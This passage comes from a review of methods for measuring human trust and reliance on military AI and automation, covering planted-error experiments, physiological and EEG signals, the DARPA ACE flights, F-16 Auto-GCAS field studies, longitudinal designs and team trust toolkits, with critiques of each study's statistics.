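A study of reliance on drafted orders needs staffs of equal size, randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Before the model is available, staffs briefly outline their own plan, including their main assumptions and the options they see. Jo and Raghavan gave their story writers up to five minutes for this, though a brigade order would need longer. Researchers can then compare the outline with the final order to see which of its original ideas a staff dropped after seeing the draft. Writing an outline first, like giving any first answer, may also make people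 less willing to follow the model, so some of the AI-assisted staffs should skip it.

The software then saves every version, along with the prompts and the sources the officer opened. Jo and Raghavan stored the text every five seconds, often enough to show whether an officer pasted a whole paragraph or built it up from notes. Without the prompts, researchers might credit the model with an idea that the officer had typed in.

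Researchers plant a few faults in the model's draft, choosing them and matching them with sound versions as in other planted-error experiments. In a long order, the faults should include a false statement, an omission and an assumption that several paragraphs depend on. The omission may be the hardest to catch, as *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, also suggests. Coders follow each fault into the final order and record whether the staff removed, questioned, kept or reworded it. They also check the paragraphs that depend on it, because the staff may correct only part of the mistake, for example by moving the tanks to the southern bridge but leaving the fuel trucks at the northern one.

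At least two other experts should grade every finished order for overall quality, without knowing about the faults or which staffs used AI. All the orders need the same layout, and the graders should guess the source of each one at the end. If they guess well above chance, the grading was not really blind.

Researchers should report the orders' grades separately from the faults that remain in them. Suppose the AI-assisted orders average a B+ and the unaided ones a B, but 60 per cent of the AI-assisted orders send tanks over a bridge too weak to hold them, compared with 20 per cent of the unaided orders. The model would have improved the orders overall, but its users would still have relied on it too much.

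## Physiological and brain measures of trust

Researchers hope to follow trust from moment to moment with eye trackers, heart monitors and electrodes, which record continuously. A pilot watching an AI fly a jet may go several minutes without accepting, rejecting or editing anything, which leaves researchers no decision to score, and a questionnaire would interrupt the pilot's monitoring. Pilots also find it harder to adjust their bodily signals than their ratings to please a commander, although being watched may itself raise their heart rate.

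### What each signal records

The table lists the inferences researchers usually draw from each signal, along with other possible causes of that signal. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes most of these inferences.

| Signal | What the equipment records | Usual inference | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, how often and for how long | Frequent looks at the machine's work mean less trust | Spare time, or a display that is hard to read |
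| Heart rate and its variability | The speed of the heartbeat and the variation in time between beats | A trusted partner reduces stress, so the heart beats more slowly and less evenly | Danger, exertion or workload |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, usually on the hand | More sweat means unease about the machine | Excitement, heat or effort |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | A strong response to a machine's error means the person expected it to be right | Surprise of any kind |
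| Blood-oxygen imaging | Blood flow to active parts of the brain | Activity in certain regions reflects trust or suspicion | Other mental work in the same regions |

EEG registers changes in brain activity within a fraction of a second. People who notice a mistake, their own or a machine's, show a characteristic electrical response, and researchers use its size to estimate how much the failure violated the person's expectations. A weak response is ambiguous because the person may have expected the failure or may not have been watching.

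The brain's response to a machine's failure is small compared with its other activity, so researchers average it over many failures. Suppose the response measures 5 microvolts and the background noise in one recording is 20 microvolts. Averaging 40 failures reduces the noise to 20 ÷ √40, or about 3 microvolts. With a machine that errs once in 50 cases, collecting 40 failures would take about 2,000 cases.

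Blood-oxygen imaging lags behind brain activity because blood flow takes several seconds to respond. Functional magnetic resonance imaging requires the person to lie still in a scanner. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy uses a wearable device that shines light through the scalp, so it is more practical in a simulator.

### Workload, stress and surprise

The main objection to these measures is that the signals also change for reasons unrelated to trust. Ranes and colleagues therefore left them out of their study of 17 Army aviators. Their earlier review had found several physiological measures practical for aeromedical work, but all tracked arousal, which they consider closer to stress than to trust.

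Suppose a pilot's heart rate jumps in 80 per cent of the moments when the pilot loses confidence in the AI, and that hard turns, radio calls or an approaching enemy make it jump in 30 per cent of other moments. If the pilot loses confidence in 5 moments out of 100, the heart rate jumps in 4 of those and in about 28 of the other 95. Only about one jump in eight would coincide with a loss of confidence.

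Researchers can reduce this problem by identifying what else affects the signal. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which phases of air combat raise a pilot's workload while an AI flies, considering factors such as the distance between aircraft and the information on the pilot's displays.

The objection is weaker for gaze, because looking at the machine's work is a form of checking. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* recommends eye tracking to supplement behavioural measures, but advises against using heart-rate variability or skin conductance as a primary measure of trust. But people also check more when they have time. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* reports that monitoring crew members switched between tasks more often than those flying, probably because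 they had attention to spare. Frequent looks may therefore reflect a light workload or good training as well as distrust.

A combination of physiological signals may predict reliance even if none of them measures trust. This would be enough for a display that warns operators before they accept bad advice, because it only needs to predict the acceptance. For this use, researchers should test the signals against reliance, not trust ratings, and check that they predict it better than simpler information, such as the phase of the mission and the number of tasks the operator has.

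### Instrumented pilots in Air Combat Evolution

DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019, using dogfighting to develop AI for air combat. DARPA's *ACE* lists methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust among the programme's aims. Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. DARPA said sensors in the cockpit gave researchers "clues" to whether the pilot trusted the AI.

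Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes a set-up in which a safety pilot in the front seat carried out control inputs generated by an AI. To the evaluation pilot in the back, who had a separate battle-management task, the AI seemed to be flying. A major measure was time per disengagement, modelled on the miles that self-driving cars travel between human takeovers. Researchers also compared the time the evaluation pilot spent looking outside to check on the AI with the time spent on the battle-management task.

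In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) reported an experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. They found that disengagements, cross-checking and a real-time measure of workload could indicate trust, and validated these measures against conventional trust ratings. With nine people, a simple correlation between people must reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the study could establish little about differences between pilots. A human also sat at the front controls, so the pilots may have felt safe whatever they thought of the AI.

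Highland and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low. Answering it from time per disengagement would require a record of how well the AI was flying at each takeover. SoarTech, an ACE contractor, planned to compare pilots' trust with the AI's capabilities.

A later experiment, partly funded through ACE, also used live flight and an AI that only appeared to be in control. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured gaze, head position, workload and trust with and without a system designed to help pilots divide their attention. With the system, trust and task performance rose and workload fell. Because trust and workload changed together, a slower pulse in such an experiment could reflect either higher trust or lower workload.

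Newer aircraft could remove the need for a human to carry out the AI's inputs. DARPA reports that F-16s equipped for AI agents to fly were in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in June 2026.

### Wrist sensors in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested a wrist-worn sensor in a realistic simulator. Scielzo and Lin both work for CAE, which sells training systems and paid for the study. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four drones against enemy air defences. The system gave a confidence score for whether each of five contacts was a real target or a decoy, and in some missions the scores were misleading. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

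Scielzo and Lin expected trust to change when participants received this news, so they compared heart rate within 30 seconds of each report with heart rate during the rest of the mission. Only the pilots' heart data were usable, because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless connection and experimenters made mistakes. After adjustment for each pilot's average, log heart rate was lower near the reports (−0.03) than at other times (−0.01), p < .01.

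This difference is about 7 per cent of a standard deviation. Such a small difference needs thousands of readings to reach significance, and readings from at most 14 pilots are not independent. The comparison also combined good news with bad, so it could not show whether trust had risen or fallen. Half of each window came before the news arrived, when the pilot might have been attacking a target. Scielzo and Lin reasonably call the relationship preliminary.

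A simple rating tracked the system's quality much more clearly. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the cockpit tablet at any time, and the rating button blinked after 45 seconds. Hartzler had used the same real-time measure. The average rating was 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good or began well, and 2.37 in the others. The ratings did not correlate significantly with how often participants followed the recommendations, but their clearer link to system quality weakens the case for sensors in tasks where an operator has time to tap a screen.

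### Brain signals and the timing of advice

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in the Dstl-funded study *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, used EEG to estimate what operators had seen when an AI misled them. They recruited 20 people and analysed data from 17. Participants viewed a dim landscape through a virtual drone's camera and decided whether each object was a target. The AI coloured the aiming mark red for a target and blue for anything else. In half the blocks it answered immediately and was right 78 per cent of the time. In the others it took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time.

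When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 50.2 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 61.1 per cent with the slow one. Baker and colleagues conclude that fast advice causes blind compliance, while a delay lets people form their own view. This is plausible, since the radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first also agreed with their AI less often. But the fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and accuracy. Participants had only 2.5 seconds to respond, and some may have answered before the slow advice appeared.

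The paper also describes the workload in the same six blocks inconsistently, as constantly high in one place and as alternating between low and high in another. If workload did alternate, it may explain part of the difference between the two AIs.

The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases, to predict whether the object was a target from each person's EEG around the moment the aiming mark appeared. When the fast AI was wrong, the classifier was right 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent for the participants' own answers. A system could use these predictions to flag when an operator accepts an AI answer that conflicts with their EEG. However, the classifier does not measure trust. The analysis also used only the part of each session and the range of response times that gave the clearest EEG patterns, which may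 have made the classifier look more accurate than it would be in continuous use.

Baker and colleagues combined data from the 17 people into simulated teams. Adding EEG raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from about 74 to 82 per cent when the fast AI was wrong. The researchers cite 11.7 million simulated team decisions as a reason for statistical confidence, but these reuse only about 5,100 individual decisions (17 people with about 300 trials each). The simulated decisions cannot show how well the method would work with new people.

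### Testing classifiers on new people and tasks

A classifier's accuracy can be misleading even within the group that provided its data. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024), a study by Southern Methodist University and CAE, used data from Hartzler's experiment, in which people directed drones to find tornado survivors. For each of 22 participants, the researchers trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the person's data and tested it on the rest. The classifier predicted whether a trust rating would be low or high for that person from a map of where they had looked during the 30 seconds before it.

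The most accurate classifier was right in 76 per cent of 1,037 test cases. It identified all the cases of low trust, and 76 per cent of its "low" labels were correct. These figures are possible only if it labelled all or almost all cases as low trust. About 788 of the cases were low, so a program that ignored the eye data and always answered "low" would be just as accurate. Gibbs and colleagues found that gaze was more scattered before low ratings, but their classifiers did not produce useful predictions from this difference.

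They also tried a model across participants, which "did not perform well". This test matters because a classifier may learn to recognise people instead of trust. Suppose one sergeant has a resting pulse of 85 and distrusts a robot, while another has a resting pulse of 60 and trusts it. A classifier trained on both might learn that a fast pulse means distrust. It would do well on other recordings of the same two sergeants but fail on a third who has a fast pulse and trusts the robot. To detect this, researchers have to keep all of a person's data out of training and test the classifier on that person.

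Testing on new tasks exposes a different error. If bad advice always comes during busy periods, a classifier may learn to detect workload, and will then fail when bad advice comes during a quiet period. A gaze classifier may also learn positions on one screen.

Testing many signals makes false discoveries more likely. *Potential Indicators of Team Trust* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) examined about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from soldiers in an Army combat-vehicle simulator. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 15 of 300 unrelated variables would correlate significantly with a trust questionnaire by chance. Heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate correlated with trust in both human teammates and autonomous systems, as would be expected if they reflected general arousal. Crowell and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and plan studies that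 deliberately change trust.

Some laboratory results are more promising. Gibbs and colleagues cite an EEG classifier by Choo and Nam that reached 94 per cent accuracy in a system-monitoring task. A convincing test for military use would be to train a classifier on one group of aviators, then apply it unchanged to new aviators using a different aid with planted errors. The classifier would be useful if it predicted better than workload and mission phase which aviators were about to accept wrong advice.

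### Motion, equipment and individual baselines

Movement affects even the more direct measures of trust. *Real-flight observations of head and trunk movements of fast jet pilots* (Lingscheid, Albracht et al., 2025) found that some of the pilots' movements seemed to reduce strain on the neck. A pilot who turns away from the AI's display may therefore be protecting their neck rather than showing confidence in the AI.

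Eye trackers are also imprecise in cockpits. *Interaction-based Implicit Calibration of Eye-Tracking* tested a method that calibrates the tracker from a pilot's interactions with the displays. With seven pilot candidates in a simulator, the method's median accuracy was between 2 and 4 degrees, or roughly 2.5 to 5 centimetres at a distance of 70 centimetres. That is accurate enough to tell whether a pilot is looking at the window or a screen, but perhaps not which of two adjacent readings the pilot is looking at. EEG data need more correction. Baker and colleagues' participants were seated in a laboratory but still moved, so the team used software to reconstruct the data lost, and removed signals from eye movements and headset strain by hand.

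People's normal heart rates and rating habits differ, so researchers usually compare each person with their own baseline. Scielzo and Lin used each pilot's average heart rate outside the periods around the reports, and Gibbs and colleagues split each person's ratings at their median. These methods make changes easier to detect but remove information about the overall level of trust. A participant who gives only 4s and 5s may be classed as having low trust when they give a 4, and a pilot who trusts a bad AI too much for the whole flight may show no departure from baseline.

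## Tracking trust over weeks, months and system updates

A single trust score cannot show whether a person's trust follows a machine's performance. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call the usual practice of measuring trust once, at the end of an experiment, a "snapshot" view. Two staff officers may both rate a planning program 5 out of 7 in June, though one gave it a 3 in January, when its plans were poor, and raised the rating as they improved, while the other gave it a 5 in January and never noticed the improvement. To tell the two officers apart, researchers need at least two ratings from each and a record of how good the plans were both times.

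### Sessions, panels, diaries and logs

| Design | Usual interval | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ratings in one session | Seconds or minutes | The effect of one success or failure | Whether the effect lasts |
| Panel study | Months | Lasting change in the same people | Events between rounds |
| Diary | A shift or a mission | Which events changed someone's mind | People who stop writing entries |
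| Usage log | Every use | Changes in reliance | The reasons for them |

In a single session, researchers control the machine's errors, so they can trace a fall in trust to a particular failure. In a panel study, they ask the same people the same questions every few months, which can show whether the fall lasted. But a new commander, a hard exercise and a software update may all come between two rounds, making it hard to tell which one changed people's trust. Diaries and logs can help by recording what happened between rounds. An officer might write in a diary that the program lost track of a bridge on Tuesday, and the log might show that the officer stopped opening the program on Wednesday. Physiological sensors record even more often, but their signals are harder to interpret.

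### A simple rule for updating trust

A made-up rule illustrates why the timing of measurements matters. Put trust on a scale from 0 to 1. After a success, trust closes 10 per cent of its gap to 1, and after a failure it loses 30 per cent of its value:

After a success: new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (1 − old trust)

After a failure: new trust = 0.7 × old trust

A pilot's trust starts at 0.50. The first success adds 0.1 × 0.50, raising it to 0.55, and after five successes it reaches 0.70. One failure then cuts it to 0.49, and five more successes return it to about 0.70. Researchers who measured trust after the fifth and eleventh events would get about the same score twice and miss the drop. If they measured it only at the start and after the sixth event, they might conclude that five successes had made no difference.

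Trust that responds to every event can still settle below the system's success rate if each failure counts for more than each success. Suppose each success closes 10 per cent of the gap between current trust and full trust, and each failure removes 30 per cent of current trust. If the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, average gains and losses balance when 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − trust) = 0.1 × 0.3 × trust, so trust will move around 0.75 rather than 0.90.

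### Models fitted to real ratings

Guo and Yang estimated such weights from data that Yang and colleagues had collected from 39 people. Each participant steered four simulated drones and checked their images for threats with help from an imperfect automatic detector. Participants rated their trust after each of the 100 trials, and the experiment lasted about an hour.

The model keeps two running totals for each person:

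Predicted trust = good total ÷ (good total + bad total)

Each success adds a fixed weight to the good total, and each failure adds a weight to the bad one. For most participants, the failure weight was larger. Unlike the made-up rule, this model gives each new event less influence as experience builds up. For example, let a success count 1 and a failure 3, and start both totals at 5. After five successes, trust is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, and a failure cuts it to 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. After 95 successes and five failures, trust is 100 ÷ 120, or 0.83, and one more failure only cuts it to 0.81.

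Guo and Yang predicted a person's trust ratings from the other 38 participants' data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for adapted versions of two earlier models. The error fell to 0.059 when they used every second rating and rose to 0.085 when they used every twenty-fifth. These results are encouraging for field studies, which cannot question people constantly. But most participants' ratings settled after the early trials, so repeating a person's last rating might have worked nearly as well, which Guo and Yang did not test.

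The model did not fit everyone. Some participants, whom Guo and Yang call oscillators, had ratings that swung widely. Others, the disbelievers, reported low trust whatever the drones did. Averaging the ratings of all 39 participants would hide both groups.

The model also requires data that a headquarters may not have, including ratings from earlier users of the same machine and a record of each success and failure, which the user must learn of immediately. A staff may wait weeks to find out whether a plan was good, or may never find out. The model also assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, so it cannot account for the updates that are likely during a long study.

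### The F-16 collision-avoidance studies

The US Air Force's research on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) followed pilots' opinions from flight testing into everyday service. When the system calculates that an F-16 is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up hard and hands control back. Its designers intended it for pilots who have lost consciousness or become disoriented. Pilots can switch it off, so leaving it on is a form of reliance. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation from ASASI, an association of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots during the system's development.

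*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), an Air Force news article, describes a case study of test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots that Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, led from 2012 to 2014. A four-year field study of operational pilots then began, with planned visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and a large survey in April 2015.

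Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report on 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base who completed an online survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes about what had raised or lowered their trust in the system, Auto-GCAS. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. To prevent these, the developers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort and rate their anxiety. They then designed Auto-GCAS to wait until a pilot would no longer consider its intervention a nuisance. The test pilots also valued the reliability they had seen in tests, the familiar pull-up, and two arrows on the display that move together as the system gets closer to acting.

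Lachance and AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* date the system's arrival in the fleet to September 2014, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the start of installation to 2013. A study that plots trust against months of experience would need the date each squadron received the system. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* used a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, taken soon after the first installations, to relate their use of the system to how useful and easy to use they found it. The survey was taken only once, so it could not show whether those opinions led to use or resulted from it.

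*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) describes the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. Pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS had grown as the system performed reliably and saved lives. They kept a healthy scepticism and blamed faults on hardware, and activations had not harmed the system's reputation. Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately.

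The change from resistance to acceptance is credible, but these studies cannot show how large it was. The first interviews were with test pilots, who had seen the system work many times, and the later ones were with operational pilots. The operational pilots also described from memory how their opinions had developed, and those who had come to like the system may have recalled their early doubts as milder than they were. Repeated ratings from the same pilots, starting before installation, would have avoided both problems.

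### Stories of saved pilots

In February 2015, a few months after the system entered service, news reports credited it with saving an F-16 over Syria. In May 2016 a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness during a manoeuvre, and the system recovered the aircraft. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trainee's later meeting with the squadron that had tested the system. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* quotes Lyons as saying that pilots initially "did not really like" a system that took control, but that it had since saved four of them.

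Such stories matter because few pilots see the system act. In one survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation. For the rest, a model based only on a person's own experience of the system's successes and failures would predict no change in trust. *TIP* (2023) proposes a model for teams of several people and robots in which trust can also spread between members.

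A save is evidence that the system can work, but four saves are not enough to work out how often it fails. That requires knowing how many times pilots needed it, including crashes it did not prevent, and how many times it intervened without need. Pilots who die cannot report what happened, and unnecessary pull-ups seldom make the news. Videos have a similar effect on trust. When researchers interviewed 131 F-16 and 35 F-22 pilots about future systems, an expert showed some of them a video of a successful test of a system for preventing mid-air collisions. The interviewers had the impression that trust rose almost at once, though one successful test is little evidence of reliability.

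Interviews may also miss over-reliance in the air. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to always save them might fly more aggressively, and Ho and colleagues found that the arrows on the display could change how pilots fly. Researchers could test this by using flight recorder data to compare how low and how steeply the same pilots dive before and after they receive the system.

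### Three years of Canadian flight tests

A later study with Canadian defence researchers, *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), had more detailed flight data but measured trust only after the flights. It reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on a small aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Three engineers and two test pilots watched synchronised cockpit videos, displays and graphs of their own flights, then estimated how much they had trusted the autopilot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust each moment had required.

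The required level of trust was low during taxiing, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. At risky moments, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. In steady flight, trust rose slowly as the autopilot held its course more precisely than the pilot could. Distinguishing trust from the level required is useful in any long study, because if a unit uses a machine less in its second year, its trust may have fallen or its missions may have become more dangerous.

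These ratings are weak evidence of what the crew felt at the time. The participants knew that the flights had ended safely, and they based their estimates partly on how often the pilot had disengaged the autopilot, so the estimates are not independent evidence that low trust caused those disengagements. Each published curve covers a single sequence, such as one take-off, so the curves do not show whether trust rose between 2021 and 2023. The engineers were also tuning the autopilot during those years, so even a clear rise could have reflected a better autopilot, a more trusting crew or both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the tests for trust research, and they plan studies designed for that purpose.

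### People who leave, tire or change their standards

Military postings remove participants from long studies. If a third of a squadron leaves each year, a four-year study that starts with 90 pilots will end with about 18 of them. Researchers can recruit the newcomers, but a pilot who joins after the system has become routine has a different starting point from one who remembers flying without it.

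Dropout can create a trend even if nobody's opinion changes. If 30 officers rate a program 5 and ten rate it 3, the average is 4.5. If the ten sceptics stop replying, the average rises to 5. Losses this large are realistic, since the number of completed forms in the linked health surveys of soldiers fell by almost half in nine months. Researchers should compare the first ratings of those who left and those who stayed, and calculate changes only for people who answered both times, though the result may still not hold for those who left.

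Frequent questionnaires can make people careless. An officer who sees the same 12 statements every Friday may start ticking the same column each time, which would look like stable trust. Shorter forms help, as do questions that appear only after an update or an unusual event. But if the questions appear only after failures, the study will record trust only at its lowest points.

The same rating can also mean different things at different times. An officer who rates "I am confident in the system" a 6 may mean in January that the program will not crash, and in July that its orders need no checking. To detect such shifts, researchers can ask officers in every round to rate the same description of an imaginary program, such as one whose plans are right eight times in ten. If those ratings fall from 5 to 4, the officers have probably become stricter, and a fall in their ratings of the real program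 may not mean that they trust it less.

### Systems that change during the study

Researchers can account for ordinary updates if they record the software version with every rating and the developers do not update every unit at once. Suppose half the headquarters receive an update in March and the others in June. If by May average trust has fallen by 0.5 points in the first group and 0.2 in the second, the update probably accounts for about 0.3 points of the first group's fall. Researchers also need to test the new version, because a fall in trust is appropriate if the update made the program worse. The F-16 research faced this issue too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the test squadron was still testing fixes to problems found in the field.

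An AI agent's behavior can change without a software update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and keep a memory between sessions. In one of its scenarios, such a system keeps a picture of activity at sea as officers relieve one another on watch. It passes on earlier observations mixed with its inferences, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. The stored material also affects what the system does next, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version is the same.

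Richard and colleagues argue that people's reliance can be calibrated only against a defined performance baseline, which a system with memory may not maintain. Suppose the system is right in 90 out of 100 cases in March, and officers expect that accuracy. By June, errors in its memory have reduced the figure to 75. If the officers still expect 90, a study that uses the March baseline will report good calibration, although they now overtrust the system. If they have noticed the decline and expect 75, the same study will wrongly report distrust.

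Approval rates cannot replace the baseline. Richard and colleagues point out that officers approve more recommendations when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes routine. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it.

Richard and colleagues also discuss ways to detect that a system has changed. Testers can run it repeatedly on the same task, from the same starting memory, to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. They can also keep a frozen copy of the system as originally certified, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its behaviour with that of the system in service. A large difference could trigger a new approval process, but it would not show which version was right, so testers would still need ground truth. Richard and colleagues base their analysis on 240 documented testing practices and on invented scenarios, not on trials of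 fielded agents, and many of the proposed methods remain unvalidated in command and control.

Their argument applies most strongly to levels of trust and overall approval rates. Researchers can still score individual decisions when they know the right answer, because an officer who accepts a wrong identification in June has made a mistake whatever the system's accuracy was in March. A long study could therefore give officers a few cases with known answers each month. It could also give a larger set to a copy of the system with its current memory, which would keep those cases out of the memory of the system in service. With 200 new cases a month, accuracy would have to fall from 90 to about 83 per cent before the difference between two months was statistically significant. Detecting a smaller decline would take more cases or several months of results.

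## Measuring trust in crews and headquarters

Two brigade staffs, each with twelve officers, use the same planning program and give it an average trust rating of 4 out of 7. All twelve officers in the first staff rate it 4, while six in the second rate it 1 and six rate it 7. The two staffs will probably treat the program's next plan very differently.

Suppose an officer who rates the program 4 passes half of its bad plans, one who rates it 7 passes all of them, and one who rates it 1 passes none. Every officer in the first staff rates the program 4, while the second staff has some who rate it 1 and others who rate it 7. If one officer reviews each plan, the first staff passes half of the bad ones, and the second passes all or none of them, depending on the reviewer. If three officers review each plan and any of them can stop it, the first staff passes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, of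 the bad plans, as long as the reviewers judge independently. In the second staff, one reviewer who rates the program 1 is enough to stop every bad plan, and probably most good ones too. A team's reliance therefore depends on how trust is distributed among its members and on who can stop a plan.

### Agreement, dispersion and reliance at one remove

Dispersion is the spread of ratings within a team, which researchers usually report as a standard deviation. It is 0 in the first staff and 3 in the second. A common index of within-group agreement compares the variance, the square of the standard deviation, with what random answers would produce:

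Agreement = 1 − observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers

If people chose all seven points equally often, the variance would be 4. The first staff scores 1, for perfect agreement. The second has a variance of 9, so it scores 1 − 9 ÷ 4, or −1.25. Researchers often report negative values as 0, which makes two opposed groups look like twelve people answering at random. Studies should therefore also publish the individual ratings. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush argue in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration* that dispersion could help explain how trust affects a team's performance.

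Asking people only how much they trust their team can miss a drop in their trust in one machine. *Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Next Generation Combat* describes an experiment with 22 teams, mostly of students, in the video game Minecraft. In each team, two operators controlled one robotic vehicle each and a third person coordinated. After a phase in which one vehicle broke down, the operators' average trust rating for their own vehicle fell from 6.3 to 5.3 out of 7, but their rating for the team stayed at about 6.4.

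In 18 of the 22 teams, the same operator's vehicle broke down, and the other operator had to go and help. The helpers' ratings of their own vehicles fell by 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the other operators. The difference is small, but it suggests that a problem with one machine can affect trust in another that still works.

A trust network maps who trusts whom and who trusts which machine. *TIP* distinguishes direct experience of a robot from indirect experience, which comes through a teammate. Indirect experience matters especially for commanders, who may rely on a machine through someone else. Suppose an operations officer accepts 90 per cent of a program's bad plans, and the colonel accepts 95 per cent of what that officer recommends. About 86 per cent of the bad plans then become orders, even if the colonel has never opened the program and would rate their trust in it 1 out of 7.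 To detect this, researchers have to ask how much the colonel trusts the officer, and whether the colonel knew which parts of the plan came from the program.

### The Army Research Laboratory's toolkit

In 2022 Andrea Krausman and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a conceptual toolkit for measuring trust in teams of several people and machines. It combines questionnaires with measures of communication, physiology, behaviour and facial expression, for use before, during and after a mission. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes software based on the toolkit that is meant to display trust in or near real time.

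The first version has one module for questionnaires and another for communication. The communication module shows who is speaking, how much and on which radio network. It also counts words in categories such as anger or positive emotion, and calculates communication-network statistics such as betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. If the logistics and intelligence sections communicate only through the operations officer, that officer has high betweenness and could pass a machine's error from one section to the other.

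None of these measures shows trust directly. A gunner may talk more than a driver because the task requires it, and a crew member may swear about something unrelated to trust, such as the weather. Neubauer and colleagues describe the communication, physiological and facial measures as promising but not fully validated.

The display uses green for high trust and red for low trust, so a crew that completely trusts a faulty robot appears green. Neubauer and colleagues say that a later version may need to use red for trust that is too high or too low. That version would need data on how well the robot is performing, which they plan to add.

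*Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) describes software that can show trust for individuals, pairs, sub-teams and the whole team. The software calculates the whole-team figure by aggregating individual scores, so that figure could hide a split like the one in the second staff unless the user also looks at the individual scores. The intended users eventually include commanders, which would invite demand effects.

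In October 2023, *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams* (Brewer, 2023) listed the physiological module as in progress and the modules for behaviour and facial expression as future work. It also described a companion tool that replays a mission's data so that a crew can review how it worked with the machine.

### Live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson

The laboratory's researchers had already used several of these methods on a firing range. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first phase of the Army's Soldier Operational Experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Twelve soldiers from one platoon took part. Eight trained as operators and gunners for armed robotic vehicles, which they controlled from inside modified armoured vehicles. The other four trained to crew the control vehicles. All twelve practised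 in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

Four robotic-vehicle crews fired live rounds in seven engagements each. Evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, mainly on how quickly the crew hit its targets, and a crew needed 70 points to qualify.

| Crew | Engagements with a qualifying score | Total out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew 3 | 7 of 7 | 689 |
| Crew 6 | 7 of 7 | 685 |
| Crew 4 | 6 of 7 | 600 |
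| Crew 7 | 3 of 7 | 299 |

Brewer and colleagues give Crew 3's total as 684, but its seven scores add up to 689. Crew 7 was the least experienced and was slow to identify and engage targets.

The soldiers rated how intelligent, safe, trustworthy and autonomous the robotic vehicle was on a scale from 1 to 7. Every average was below the neutral 4. For trustworthiness, the operators' average was 1.57 and the gunners' was 3.50. The operators' averages and standard deviations are consistent with seven completed forms, and only one set of seven whole-number ratings gives their trustworthiness figures: five 1s, a 2 and a 4. The operators' low average therefore came from near agreement that the vehicle was untrustworthy. The gunners' figures are consistent with six forms. That makes 13 forms for eight soldiers, so some soldiers probably answered more than once.

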